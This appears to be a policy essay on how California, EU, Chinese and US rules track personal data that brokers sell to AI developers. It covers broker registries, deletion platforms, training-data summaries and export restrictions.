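The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 361* (2025), an amendment signed in October 2025, now requires brokers to state when they register whether they shared or sold data in the past year to the federal government, other state governments, the police, buyers linked to four foreign countries, or "a developer of a GenAI system or model". A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a system that generates content such as text or images.

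Brokers answer only yes or no, without identifying the customer, describing the data or disclosing whether the customer wanted it for training. The definition also covers many companies besides the big AI labs, such as a bank that builds its own chatbot. A broker that sold credit reports to an AI company's finance department would have to answer yes, but a broker could truthfully answer no if its customer repackaged the data and resold it to an AI lab.

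### The brokers that said yes

CalPrivacy published the brokers' first answers in March 2026. The registry listed more than 500 brokers, including General Motors, T-Mobile and LexisNexis, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 32 that sell to developers of generative AI, or about 6% of the registry.

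Anyone can filter CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry* by type of recipient and download the brokers' answers. The privacy nonprofit EPIC did this for foreign sales. EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026) lists 33 brokers, nine of which also declared sales to generative AI developers:

| Broker | Main business |
|---|---|
| Brandwatch, Meltwater, Socialgist | Collecting social media posts, forum discussions or news |
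| Clay, Warmly | Helping sales teams find and identify potential customers |
| Moody's, PitchBook | Financial and company information |
| MaxMind | Estimating where internet addresses are located |
| Similarweb | Measuring website traffic |

Because EPIC selected brokers that reported foreign sales, these nine may not be typical of the 32. Still, most of them sell business information or public posts, not the phone-location records at issue in the FTC's cases. Socialgist is perhaps the most obvious supplier of training data, since it sells text that people wrote online.

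Within two days of EPIC's article, seven of the 33 brokers told EPIC that they had reported foreign sales by mistake. Clay and Warmly were among them, but the corrections EPIC reports concern foreign sales, not sales to AI developers. EPIC pointed out that other brokers may have left out sales they did make. These omissions are harder to find, because a broker has no reason to complain about being left off a list.

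### Fines for missing and false registrations

In September, CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warned brokers that they owe $200 for each day that incorrect information appears in the registry, even if the mistake was honest. In one of its examples, a broker sells information to a startup designing a fast chatbot. The agency leaves the broker to decide whether the startup counts as a developer of generative AI, though the startup almost certainly does under the statute's definition.

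The statute sets a $200 daily fine for failing to register "as required by this section", and CalPrivacy reads this to include registering with false information. A broker could challenge that reading in court. Even if the agency is right, hiding a sale for a year would bring a fine of $73,000, which is small compared with the price of a large data deal.

CalPrivacy reports that it has brought several actions over reporting errors. The three fines described in *California Data Broker Developments*, the law firm Rutan's summary of enforcement in August and September 2026, were for registering late or not at all. LocateSmarter was ordered to pay $116,490, partly for breaking the rules on consumer opt-outs, and Cybba agreed to pay $52,400. SalesIntel Research must pay $36,400, which equals $200 a day for 182 days. The decision also requires SalesIntel to process deletion requests through the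 state's new platform (CalPrivacy, 2026).

### One deletion request for every broker

Californians have been able to file deletion requests through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) since January 2026. *Explaining data broker* (Rijo, 2026) reported that it listed 575 brokers in September. Without DROP, someone who wanted to be removed from every broker's files would have had to find and contact each company separately.

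Since 1 August 2026, each broker has had to check the platform for deletion requests at least once every 45 days. Within 45 days of receiving a request, it must delete all the personal information it holds about that person and tell its service providers and contractors to do the same. It must then repeat the deletion at least every 45 days, in case a supplier has sent it the same records again. It also may not sell or share new information about the person. The person can cancel the request or exempt particular brokers.

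The Delete Act gives people a broader deletion right than the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the state's general privacy law. The CCPA's right covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and brokers usually get their information from someone else. The Delete Act also covers inferences, such as a guess about someone's health or income. Brokers may keep data that they need for certain purposes listed in the CCPA, and data that some federal laws govern, but they may not use it for anything else.

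A broker that fails to delete data owes $200 per request per day. If 5,000 people file requests and a broker ignores them all, it owes $1 million a day once its deadline has passed. The fine for not registering stays at $200 a day however many people are in the broker's files, so ignoring deletion requests can cost far more. The deletion fine applies to any broker required to register, so a broker cannot avoid it by staying off the registry.

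The money goes into a state fund that pays for the registry and its enforcement. The people whose data the broker kept receive none of it. Unless there has been a data breach, they generally cannot sue under either law and can only complain to CalPrivacy.

### Whether deletion reaches the buyer or its model

A deletion request does not reach an AI developer that bought the data before the request. SB 361 requires the broker to pass the request to "service providers or contractors", which in California law are companies that handle data on the broker's behalf under a contract limiting what they do with it. A developer that buys data for its own purposes is a third party, and the bill does not require brokers to tell third parties about a deletion. It also does not mention trained models.

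Under the CCPA's older deletion right, a business that deletes a person's information must also notify the third parties to whom it sold the information, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But this right covers only information collected from the person, so it seldom helps with a broker's files. A DROP request covers more of the broker's data but does not require the broker to notify buyers.

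A buyer that resells the data becomes a data broker itself, so it must register and check DROP, where it receives the same deletion request directly. A request can therefore reach any number of brokers covered by California law, but it can stop at the first company that keeps the record for its own use. For training data, that company is usually the developer.

The deletion laws are harder to apply to the developer's model. Since 2025, the CCPA has stated that personal information can exist in several formats, including AI systems that can output it, so a broker that trained such a model on its own files might have to remove someone's details from the model. But a developer that isn't a broker has no duty under the Delete Act, and the CCPA's deletion right does not apply to it either because it did not collect the information from the person.

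DROP is more useful for preventing future sales, because after deletion a broker can't include the person in the next file it sells to an AI company. Someone who filed in January 2026 had no assurance of this until August, when brokers first had to act.

### How many brokers complied before the platform

Researchers had already found that many brokers ignored California's earlier rules. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) examined all 522 brokers registered in 2025. By 1 July of that year, each broker had to publish figures on five kinds of privacy request it received in 2024, including requests to delete data and to stop selling it. The researchers read every broker's privacy policy in June 2025 and again 45 days after the deadline.

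Only 9% of the brokers fully complied, and 45% published no figures. A broker that left out even one kind of request did not count as fully compliant, but even for deletion requests, only 53% of brokers reported how many they had received. The brokers' filings with the state could not supply the missing figures, because the agency's system replaced blanks with zeros, which made a broker that had not answered look the same as one that had received no requests.

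The researchers then tested how brokers let people make requests. They sampled 50 brokers from each of five groups, one for brokers that published no request figures and four based on how many requests the others reported, and weighted the results to represent all 522. They estimate that 43% of brokers did not offer a way to exercise all six CCPA rights, 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it, and 64% added at least one obstacle, such as making people submit the same details on separate forms. One broker required eight CAPTCHAs in a row.

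Among brokers that published totals, the median number of requests was 3,268 and the highest was about 29.6 million. Brokers that reported requests said they had fulfilled most of them, but the researchers could not verify this.

For a second study, *Let My Data Go*, van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, sent opt-out and deletion requests to every registered broker. Most brokers seemed to comply, but a significant fraction did not and many never replied. The two studies are compatible, because a broker can answer requests properly and still fail to publish its figures. The requests were for invented people, about whom the brokers presumably held no records, so the study tested whether brokers responded, not whether they deleted anything.

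DROP removes the separate forms and CAPTCHAs, which made up most of the obstacles the Stanford team counted. It doesn't show whether a broker has erased a record. From 2028, each broker must hire an independent auditor every three years, but must give CalPrivacy the report only if the agency asks for it. Until then, the agency will depend on complaints and its own investigations. It also has to find the brokers that never registered. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research on four states' registries that found hundreds of brokers registered in one state but not in others, though some may have had a lawful reason for not registering elsewhere.

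### What developers must publish

California's other law, AB 2013, applies to the buyer. In force since January 2026, it requires developers of generative AI to post "a high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must give the datasets' sources or owners, the types and approximate number of data points, and when the data was collected. It must also state whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer generated synthetic data, and whether the datasets "were purchased or licensed".

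AB 2013 comes closest to covering brokers by requiring developers to disclose whether they bought or licensed data, but a developer can comply without naming a supplier or giving a price. The requirement to give "the sources or owners" could be more useful. Developers would have to name their brokers if it means the companies that supplied each dataset, but not if it means general kinds of source, such as the web or books.

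The leading developers have taken the second view. Shen and colleagues compared the first statements from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's was short and mentioned "data that we partner with third parties to access". Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube to Gemini, and acknowledged that its datasets might include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic published the most detailed statement and tried to address every item on the statutory list, including how it acquired and processed data. None of the three statements was specific enough for a person to find out whether a developer had bought their records.

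The law's vagueness is partly the result of lobbying. The original bill would have required "a description" of the datasets. After industry groups objected that this was impractical and threatened trade secrets, legislators reduced the requirement to a high-level summary and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. They also limited the law to generative AI. European regulators require a similar summary but give developers a standard form, which makes their answers easier to compare.

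### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and forces it to speak, in breach of the First. Its complaint described AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how it trains its models. It also argued that the law does not explain what consumers would gain from the information.

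In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show that the law would expose them, and that its free speech claim was unlikely to succeed. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal is about whether to suspend the law before trial, so the court can decide it without settling whether the law is constitutional.

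xAI's case depends on how much the law requires. If OpenAI's and Google's short statements are enough, a developer can comply without revealing anything a competitor could use, and xAI has little to protect. If the law requires a list of datasets and their owners, xAI has a stronger argument, because a competitor could learn which suppliers are worth paying. But the public would then learn something useful as well. California can defend the law most easily by reading it narrowly, which also makes it least useful for tracing data.

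### Three reasons disclosure may not work

Shen and colleagues think disclosure laws for AI data fail in three ways, which they call gaps in specification, enforcement and impact. The specification gap is the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. People who want to know whether a model was trained on their personal information need to be able to ask about a particular record. Under AB 2013, they can learn only whether the datasets contain personal information, which for a large language model is almost always yes. No law the researchers examined lets people ask about particular records. Shen and colleagues also list the names of data vendors and the contracts with them as possible disclosures, but they do not match either to any existing law.

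AB 2013 gives no agency the job of enforcing it. The attorney general would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff must have lost money because of the missing disclosure, and can win only an order to comply or the return of the money. Obeying the disclosure law may cost a developer more than breaking it, because disclosing that it trained on copyrighted or personal data gives plaintiffs evidence for much larger claims.

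They draw a comparison with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products in its random samples misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the agency and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random testing. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content, because an inspector with only the finished model can't measure what went into it.

The *impact gap* remains even if companies disclose accurately. Consumers may not understand the disclosures, or may have no alternative if every good model was trained in much the same way. Companies can also comply without changing what they do. After American law began requiring food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for including it on the label than for leaving it out.

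The broker registry partly tests these arguments because it avoids some of AB 2013's faults, with a standard form, a responsible agency and a daily fine. Brokers still filed wrong answers, which supports the researchers' view that someone has to check. But publication also led seven companies to correct the record within two days, after a nonprofit read their filings. Stanford's researchers could count the brokers selling to AI developers only because the state had required brokers to answer. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else.

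The argument about impact is therefore weaker than the other two. Few consumers will choose a chatbot based on its AB 2013 statement, but a reporter or lawyer might use a detailed one.

### Trying to trace one sale

Suppose a broker has a file on Ana's brother that includes his address, employer and forum posts. In 2025 it sells the file to an AI developer. The two companies must then disclose the following.

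| | Broker's registration | Developer's AB 2013 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Other party | Whether any customer develops generative AI | "Sources or owners" of datasets, which leading developers describe in general terms |
| Data sold | Kinds of data the broker collects, whoever buys them | Types of data, and whether they include personal information |
| Amount | Nothing | Number of data points, in general ranges |
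| Date | Sales in the previous calendar year | When the data was collected and first used |
| Terms | Nothing | Whether datasets were purchased or licensed |
| Penalty for a false answer | $200 a day | Up to $2,500 per violation, if the attorney general sues |

The two disclosures share no field that identifies the sale. If four developers said they had bought datasets containing personal information, there would be 128 possible pairings with the 32 brokers, and nothing in the disclosures would rule any of them out. The true buyer might also be a fifth developer whose statement was vaguer. The dates do not help much, because the registry covers one calendar year, while a developer's summary can cover data gathered over many years.

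Ana's brother could ask each broker what data about him it had sold, but the CCPA entitles him to learn only the categories of buyers, not their names. Few people make these requests. Among the 36% of brokers that reported figures, the median was two in a year. If he instead asks a broker to delete his data, the developer still keeps its copy, and the deletion may destroy the best evidence of where the developer got it.

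In an investigation, CalPrivacy can demand a data broker's sales records, identify an AI developer that bought the data, and look for a matching entry in the training-data summary that AB 2013 requires the developer to publish. It would still need the developer's own records to establish whether the data was used to train a model, and it does not enforce AB 2013. Stanford HAI notes that little is known about how AI developers use data from brokers, and that no law requires them to disclose it in detail.

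A small change would let CalPrivacy match brokers' sales to AI developers' purchases. Brokers could name the developers they sold to, and developers could name their suppliers. Companies would object that supplier lists are valuable secrets, but the agency could keep them confidential, since SB 361 already requires it to collect some answers that it is not allowed to publish. An investigator could then find sales that only one side had reported. The method would miss any sale that both companies concealed or that passed through a reseller outside California's law.

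## European rules on datasets bought from third parties

California requires brokers and developers to report some of their dealings, but it does not require developers to check how their suppliers got the data. The European Union nearly adopted such a check. Experts drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI proposed one in 2024, weakened it in March 2025 and dropped it that July.

### How the check disappeared from the code

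Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law lets anyone copy works for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not opted out by reserving that use. The policy must cover these opt-outs. Developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply with the article.

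*Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a blog post by the law firm Slaughter and May, says the second draft of the code had the strictest provisions on suppliers. Before signing a contract for a third-party dataset, developers would have made reasonable efforts to assess whether it complied with copyright law. For private datasets, they would also have sought an assurance from each supplier that it followed EU copyright law. The US Federal Trade Commission required similar checks by location brokers, but only by the few companies it had accused.

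*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, introduced in March 2025 by the copyright group's leaders, Peukert and Castets-Renard, reduced the check to whether the supplier's crawler had obeyed robots.txt. A developer that trained on material someone else had scraped, without the owners' permission, would make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about this. It could read the supplier's website or ask the supplier. The drafters added that developers were not committing themselves to verify the data's copyright status. They did not tell developers what to do if the crawler had ignored robots.txt, so a developer could find this out and buy the data anyway.

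Fortune (2025) quoted major copyright owners who said the draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" when crawlers reach their work. In *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025), Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future objected to the draft's focus on crawling, pointing out that the AI Act's copyright duty covers works however a developer acquires them. For example, developers would have promised to try to keep their crawlers off pirate sites, but that promise would not have covered Meta's BitTorrent downloads of pirated books.

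The final code, published on 10 July 2025, has no measure on data that someone else collected. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for users' rights in copyright, reports in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the drafting group's chair blamed this on criticism from "all categories of stakeholders". Developers presumably did not want to answer for their suppliers, and rights holders had little reason to defend a question that led to no action.

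At the same time, the drafters tightened the rules on developers' own crawling. Slaughter and May noted, for instance, that a promise of reasonable efforts to avoid listed piracy sites became a firm commitment. These rules also cover crawlers that someone else runs on a developer's behalf, but not a finished dataset that the developer buys from a scraper. Judge Engelmayer's ruling in the Reddit case left a similar gap, because it relied on the claim that Perplexity ran the searches itself.

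### What copyright law still requires

A developer that signs the code must still comply with copyright law. Loading a purchased dataset creates new copies, and each needs permission or an exception. The text and data mining exception applies only if the developer has lawful access to the work and the owner has not reserved its rights. Neither condition depends on what the developer knew, so on a plain reading an opt-out can bind a buyer who was unaware of it. A website's terms of service rarely bind such a buyer.

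In practice the opt-out is easy to lose because it usually sits in a file on the owner's website, and the buyer receives the text without that file. The owner may also have opted out after the scraper's visit but before the developer made its copies, and the directive that created the exception does not specify which date counts. COMMUNIA adds that robots.txt works poorly for music and film because other companies' platforms distribute them. A musician, for example, cannot edit a streaming site's robots.txt.

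European law also has an exception for research organisations, and copyright owners cannot opt out of it. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied it to LAION, the nonprofit that supplied Stable Diffusion's image lists, after a photographer sued over a picture that LAION had downloaded to compare with its caption. This resembles the arrangement Andy Baio complained of, in which a nonprofit does copying that would be riskier for a company. But LAION published links to images, so a company that follows them makes its own copies and needs its own legal basis.

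Lawyers still disagree about whether the general exception covers AI training. A 2025 report for the European Parliament argued that it does not. By contrast, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), written to advise the EU's Court of Justice, accepts that training involves copying but finds that applying the exception would neither conflict with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harm their owners. If the Court agrees, disputes over purchased data will mostly be about lawful access and opt-outs.

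Even a publisher with a clear opt-out has to show that a developer used its work, and the case, *Like Company v Google*, also illustrates how hard that is. Szpunar thought the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on articles by Like Company, the publisher that brought the case.

Szpunar also considered whether EU copyright can protect owners against training done outside the Union, where companies train many of the leading models. Under the AI Act's preamble, any developer placing a model on the EU market should respect opt-outs wherever it did the training. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can rely on the preamble against a developer, but a preamble does not give a publisher a right to sue.

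### What developers must publish about purchased data

The European Commission says the form for public summaries of training data is mandatory, unlike the code. How much a developer must publish about a dataset depends on how it got the data. If a scraper copies a newspaper's website and the text later reaches a developer, what the newspaper can learn from the summary depends on how the developer got the text.

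| How the text reaches the developer | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| The developer crawls the site or hires someone to do it | The crawler's name, the dates, and the largest 10% of domains by amount of content |
| It downloads a large free dataset | The dataset's name and a link |
| It downloads a smaller free dataset | A general description of such datasets |
| It buys a licence from the newspaper or its representative | That it has such licences, and the types of data, such as text or images |
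| It buys the scraper's private file | A general description, unless the dataset is already publicly known |

A free dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the developer's public data of that type. Small companies need to list only 5% of scraped domains, or 1,000 if that is fewer.

The newspaper most needs the information when the developer bought the scraper's file, because it knows nothing about that sale, whereas it would already know about a licence it had sold. But this is also when it learns least, since the developer may describe the purchase in a sentence. The Commission also recommends that developers tell owners, on request, whether they scraped a site that is missing from the list, but this is voluntary and covers only what the developer itself scraped.

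The European Commission designed other parts of the form to prevent evasion. Developers cannot split a large public dataset to get under the 3% threshold. If they train on the output of an unreleased model, they may have to describe what that model was trained on, partly to stop them from using synthetic data to avoid the other questions. The form has no equivalent safeguard for private files, which the Commission treats as commercially sensitive. It also leaves out text that a system looks up while answering a question, as Perplexity allegedly did with Reddit's posts, unless the model learns from that text.

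Open Future wanted exact figures for the size and make-up of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for settling for broad ranges. The top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. A developer already in that range could add a purchased archive of a trillion tokens without changing the range it reports.

### The first five summaries

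In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish summaries of training content began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for every summary they could find. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), they scored each one on up to 242 questions, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. They gave the important questions more weight and converted the results into grades for transparency and usefulness.

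They found four documents that providers had published to meet the requirement, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also graded a similar file, titled "Data Summary", that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model, though nothing indicated that Microsoft meant it as the summary the AI Act requires. The Swiss document did best, with an A and an A+, while Microsoft's file got a D and an F. Instead of stating whether it used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

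The researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google put brief descriptions of training data in the documents accompanying GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and Mistral added a section to its technical documentation. All three were far less detailed than the form requires.

The good grades are weak evidence of how well the form works for purchased data. Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative and SpeakLeash apparently had no private datasets to report, and Bria trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little information. Bria got its A for usefulness by properly filling in a short form. A photographer could not use the completed form to find out which picture library had sold their work.

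### What the large developers have published since

The large developers mostly waited to publish their summaries until the AI Office was about to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that by 7 August the researchers' group had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing. The summaries' average grade was about C for transparency and lower for usefulness.

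The lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most listed Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots, so a publisher who knew the version could check whether it included their pages. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary.

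By December the lab, known as AIAL, had found about twice as many summaries as before, including some from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were still getting Cs and Ds.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated the day before the model's release in September, shows how little a developer may disclose about purchased data. OpenAI described its private third-party datasets as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts" and said it had obtained them lawfully. It did not specify the nature of the content, such as whether it includes personal data or copyrighted work, which developers are asked to give on the form. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", to the yes and no options on whether it had licences from rights holders, then described broad partnerships that might include access to archives. It listed crawled domains only by kind, such as "legal and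 government resources", without naming any.

When OpenAI uses free web datasets, it tries to apply the opt-outs that site owners addressed to its own crawler. This goes further than the measure dropped from the code, which would only have required developers to try to find out whether the original crawler had obeyed robots.txt. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar check for the private datasets it obtains.

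### The AI Office's first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The Office asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the recipients had either not published a summary or not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. By that account, a company that had published a vague summary and answered the informal questions might not have received a request.

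Companies must answer the office's requests. If a company does not, the office can send a further request and then fine it. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, including the duty to publish a summary, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether the developer trained on a particular work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission's follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November were about safety incidents.

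The office can learn much more than the public. The AI Act requires most developers to document the type and origin of their training data and how they obtained it, and to give the office this documentation on request. An official could therefore ask OpenAI to name the suppliers it left out of its summary. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These are useful for purchased data because a supplier's employee may be the only person outside the developer who knows about a sale.

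### When someone else trained the model unlawfully

Copyright rules and the summary form mainly concern the developer, but European data protection law can also bind a company that only uses the finished model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on people.

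If a developer trains a model on personal data without a legal basis and then supplies it to a bank, the board's view of the bank's use depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The board assumes neither that it does nor that it doesn't, and considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data by asking it questions, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. Researchers have recovered long passages of books from commercial chatbots, so the developer of a large language model may find it hard to prove that its model is anonymous.

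If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not cover its operation, and the unlawful training does not make the bank's use of it unlawful. The bank must still comply with the law when it uses the model on its customers' data. If the model contains personal data, the bank needs to assess appropriately whether the developer built it unlawfully. The board expects the bank to consider where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. Riskier uses require a more thorough assessment, so a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants would have to do more than a shop that uses one to write product descriptions.

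The board does not let the bank rely entirely on the developer's word. Makers of high-risk AI systems must sign a declaration that their product complies with EU rules, including data protection law. Regulators may take the declaration into account, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The developer in Ana's story had only a warranty from the labelling firm, which would carry limited weight under this approach.

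A developer that trains a model and runs it itself gets no such benefit from careful checking. Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training affects the later use. If a regulator has ordered the developer to delete the unlawfully processed data, the developer cannot keep using that data in the model.

The assessment's weak point is the limited information available to the bank. The bank is supposed to consider the source of the training data, but the Commission lets the developer leave its private suppliers out of the public summary. The AI Act partly makes up for this by requiring developers to give companies that build on their models some documentation on the type and origin of the data. But a developer that bought a file from a broker may know only the broker's name. The bank could ask where the data came from, get that name and stop there, much as Gravy Analytics collected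 questionnaires from its suppliers and filed them away.

Critics can fairly object that the rule on anonymous models lets developers launder data. A company could gather personal data illegally, train a model on it, make sure nobody can extract it, and sell the model for customers to use freely. The board's position follows from the law, which protects personal data and so does not apply to a model that contains none. The developer is still liable for the training. Regulators can fine it or order it to erase the unlawful part of its dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate.

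European regulators can also act against recipients more easily than the FTC could act against Clarifai, which had made no promises to OkCupid's users. Under the GDPR, a company in Clarifai's position would need its own legal basis for using the photos, whatever OkCupid had promised. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts, so a judge could still disagree about how much checking a customer must do.

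### China's rule on commercial suppliers

China adopted roughly the check that the European drafters dropped. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets security requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. It developed from a technical document that a government standards committee issued in 2024.

A company that uses commercial training data must have a legally valid contract with the supplier. The supplier must make commitments about the data's source, quality and security, and provide supporting material. If the supplier cannot do this, the company should not use the data. The company must also review the data, commitments and supporting material itself. For open datasets, it needs the licence. For data it collects itself, it must keep records and respect refusals of collection, such as those in robots.txt files.

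Unlike the third European draft, the Chinese rule specifies what happens when a supplier cannot vouch for its data. The standard is formally only recommended, but regulators use its requirements when assessing services that must register before launch, so companies have a practical reason to follow it.

The requirements are meant partly to protect copyright owners, but records of where data came from also help officials control what models learn. Under the same standard, companies are to sample each source before using it and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political material the government bans. Companies do much of the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it, and the results are not normally public, so outsiders cannot tell how often a company has rejected a supplier.

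A supplier can also sign a false commitment. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. If so, a contract and a vendor's written assurance about the source could have met the documentation requirements, even though Anthropic's terms forbade the use and the people in the conversations may never have agreed to the sale. Only SenseTime's own review of the vendor's evidence could have caught this, and SenseTime had an interest in getting the data.

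## US rules written to follow sensitive data through resale

China's standard makes AI companies check where their data came from. Since April 2025, the US Justice Department has instead made companies that sell Americans' sensitive data take some responsibility for where it goes next. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, restricts the sharing of both genetic data and the AI models trained on it. In 2026, scientists proposed graded controls on data that could help a model design dangerous viruses.

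### Which sales the Justice Department bans

The Justice Department's main concerns are spying and blackmail. It sets out the rule and the reasons for it in *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which cites an investigation by the magazine WIRED. WIRED's reporters bought phone location data from a US broker and used it to track people at military bases in Germany, one of which reportedly stores American nuclear weapons.

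The rule lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as "countries of concern". It also applies to "covered persons", who include companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by them, their foreign employees, and people who mainly live there. It covers data about Americans in quantities above certain thresholds.

| Type of data | Applies to data on more than |
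|---|---|
| Genomes | 100 people |
| Other "'omic" data, such as large-scale measurements of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

The totals run over 12 months and combine all dealings between the same two parties, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large file into small ones. The rule still applies if the seller removes names or encrypts the file. It sets no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

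American companies may not sell or license this data to a country of concern or a covered person. Companies may still give covered persons access to most of it through a job, a service contract or an investment, if they follow federal security requirements and, since October 2025, audit the arrangement. The rule also bans those arrangements for human 'omic data.

Every American company in a chain of sales has this duty, regardless of its contracts. The codified text, the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, gives the example of an app that passes its users' data to an American advertising exchange, which passes it to advertisers based in a country of concern. The exchange breaks the rule, not the app. By contrast, Ana's photo site could bind only the aggregator that signed its contract.

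The rule does not stop an American AI developer from buying the same file and training on it. It also excludes data that is lawfully available to the public, but still covers face scans that a company extracts from public photos.

### Buyers in other countries

Data could still reach China through a buyer in a country such as France. An American company that sells covered data to any other foreign buyer must therefore make the buyer agree by contract not to resell it to a country of concern or a covered person. If the seller learns or suspects that the buyer has broken this agreement, it must tell the Justice Department within 14 days. The department rejected commenters' requests to exempt minor or good-faith breaches because any such resale gives the data to someone the rule is supposed to keep it from.

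The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a compliance guide, offers a sample contract clause and suggests that buyers periodically certify their compliance. The department warns sellers not to rely on the clause alone and expects them to take reasonable steps to check on their buyers. It has not prescribed those steps because companies' risks differ.

A seller breaks the rule only if it knew what was happening or reasonably should have known. Most commenters on this point wanted the department to drop "reasonably should have known", but the department kept it to catch sellers that suspect a buyer and deliberately avoid finding out more.

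### AI models trained on the data

In one of the rule's examples, the US subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The chatbot can reproduce the health data when prompted. Although the subscription does not mention the data, the subsidiary breaks the rule because it knew or should have known that subscribers could extract the data.

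In reply to a comment on another example, the department explained that the core question is whether a model could reveal its training data. Access to a model trained on covered data does not, by itself, count as access to the data. So although an American company may not sell a Chinese company the health records of 20,000 Americans, it may sell that company a model trained on the records, provided nobody can extract them from the model.

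The European Data Protection Board treats anonymous models similarly. The distinction suits the American rule better, because a foreign government cannot use personal records for blackmail if it cannot extract them from the model. But the buyer still gets what the model learned about Americans in general, such as how to recognise impulsive gamblers. The rule is stricter about exporting raw data for training. In another example, a US operator of self-driving cars may not sell the cars' location data to its parent company in a country of concern to help the parent develop AI.

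### Enforcement so far

For the first 90 days, the department gave low priority to civil enforcement against companies trying in good faith to comply, according to Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025). Violators can now face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In Law360's *DOJ Poised to Pounce on Data Security Violators*, a former federal prosecutor predicted that subpoenas would follow soon. The department does not appear to have announced a penalty or prosecution under the rule since then.

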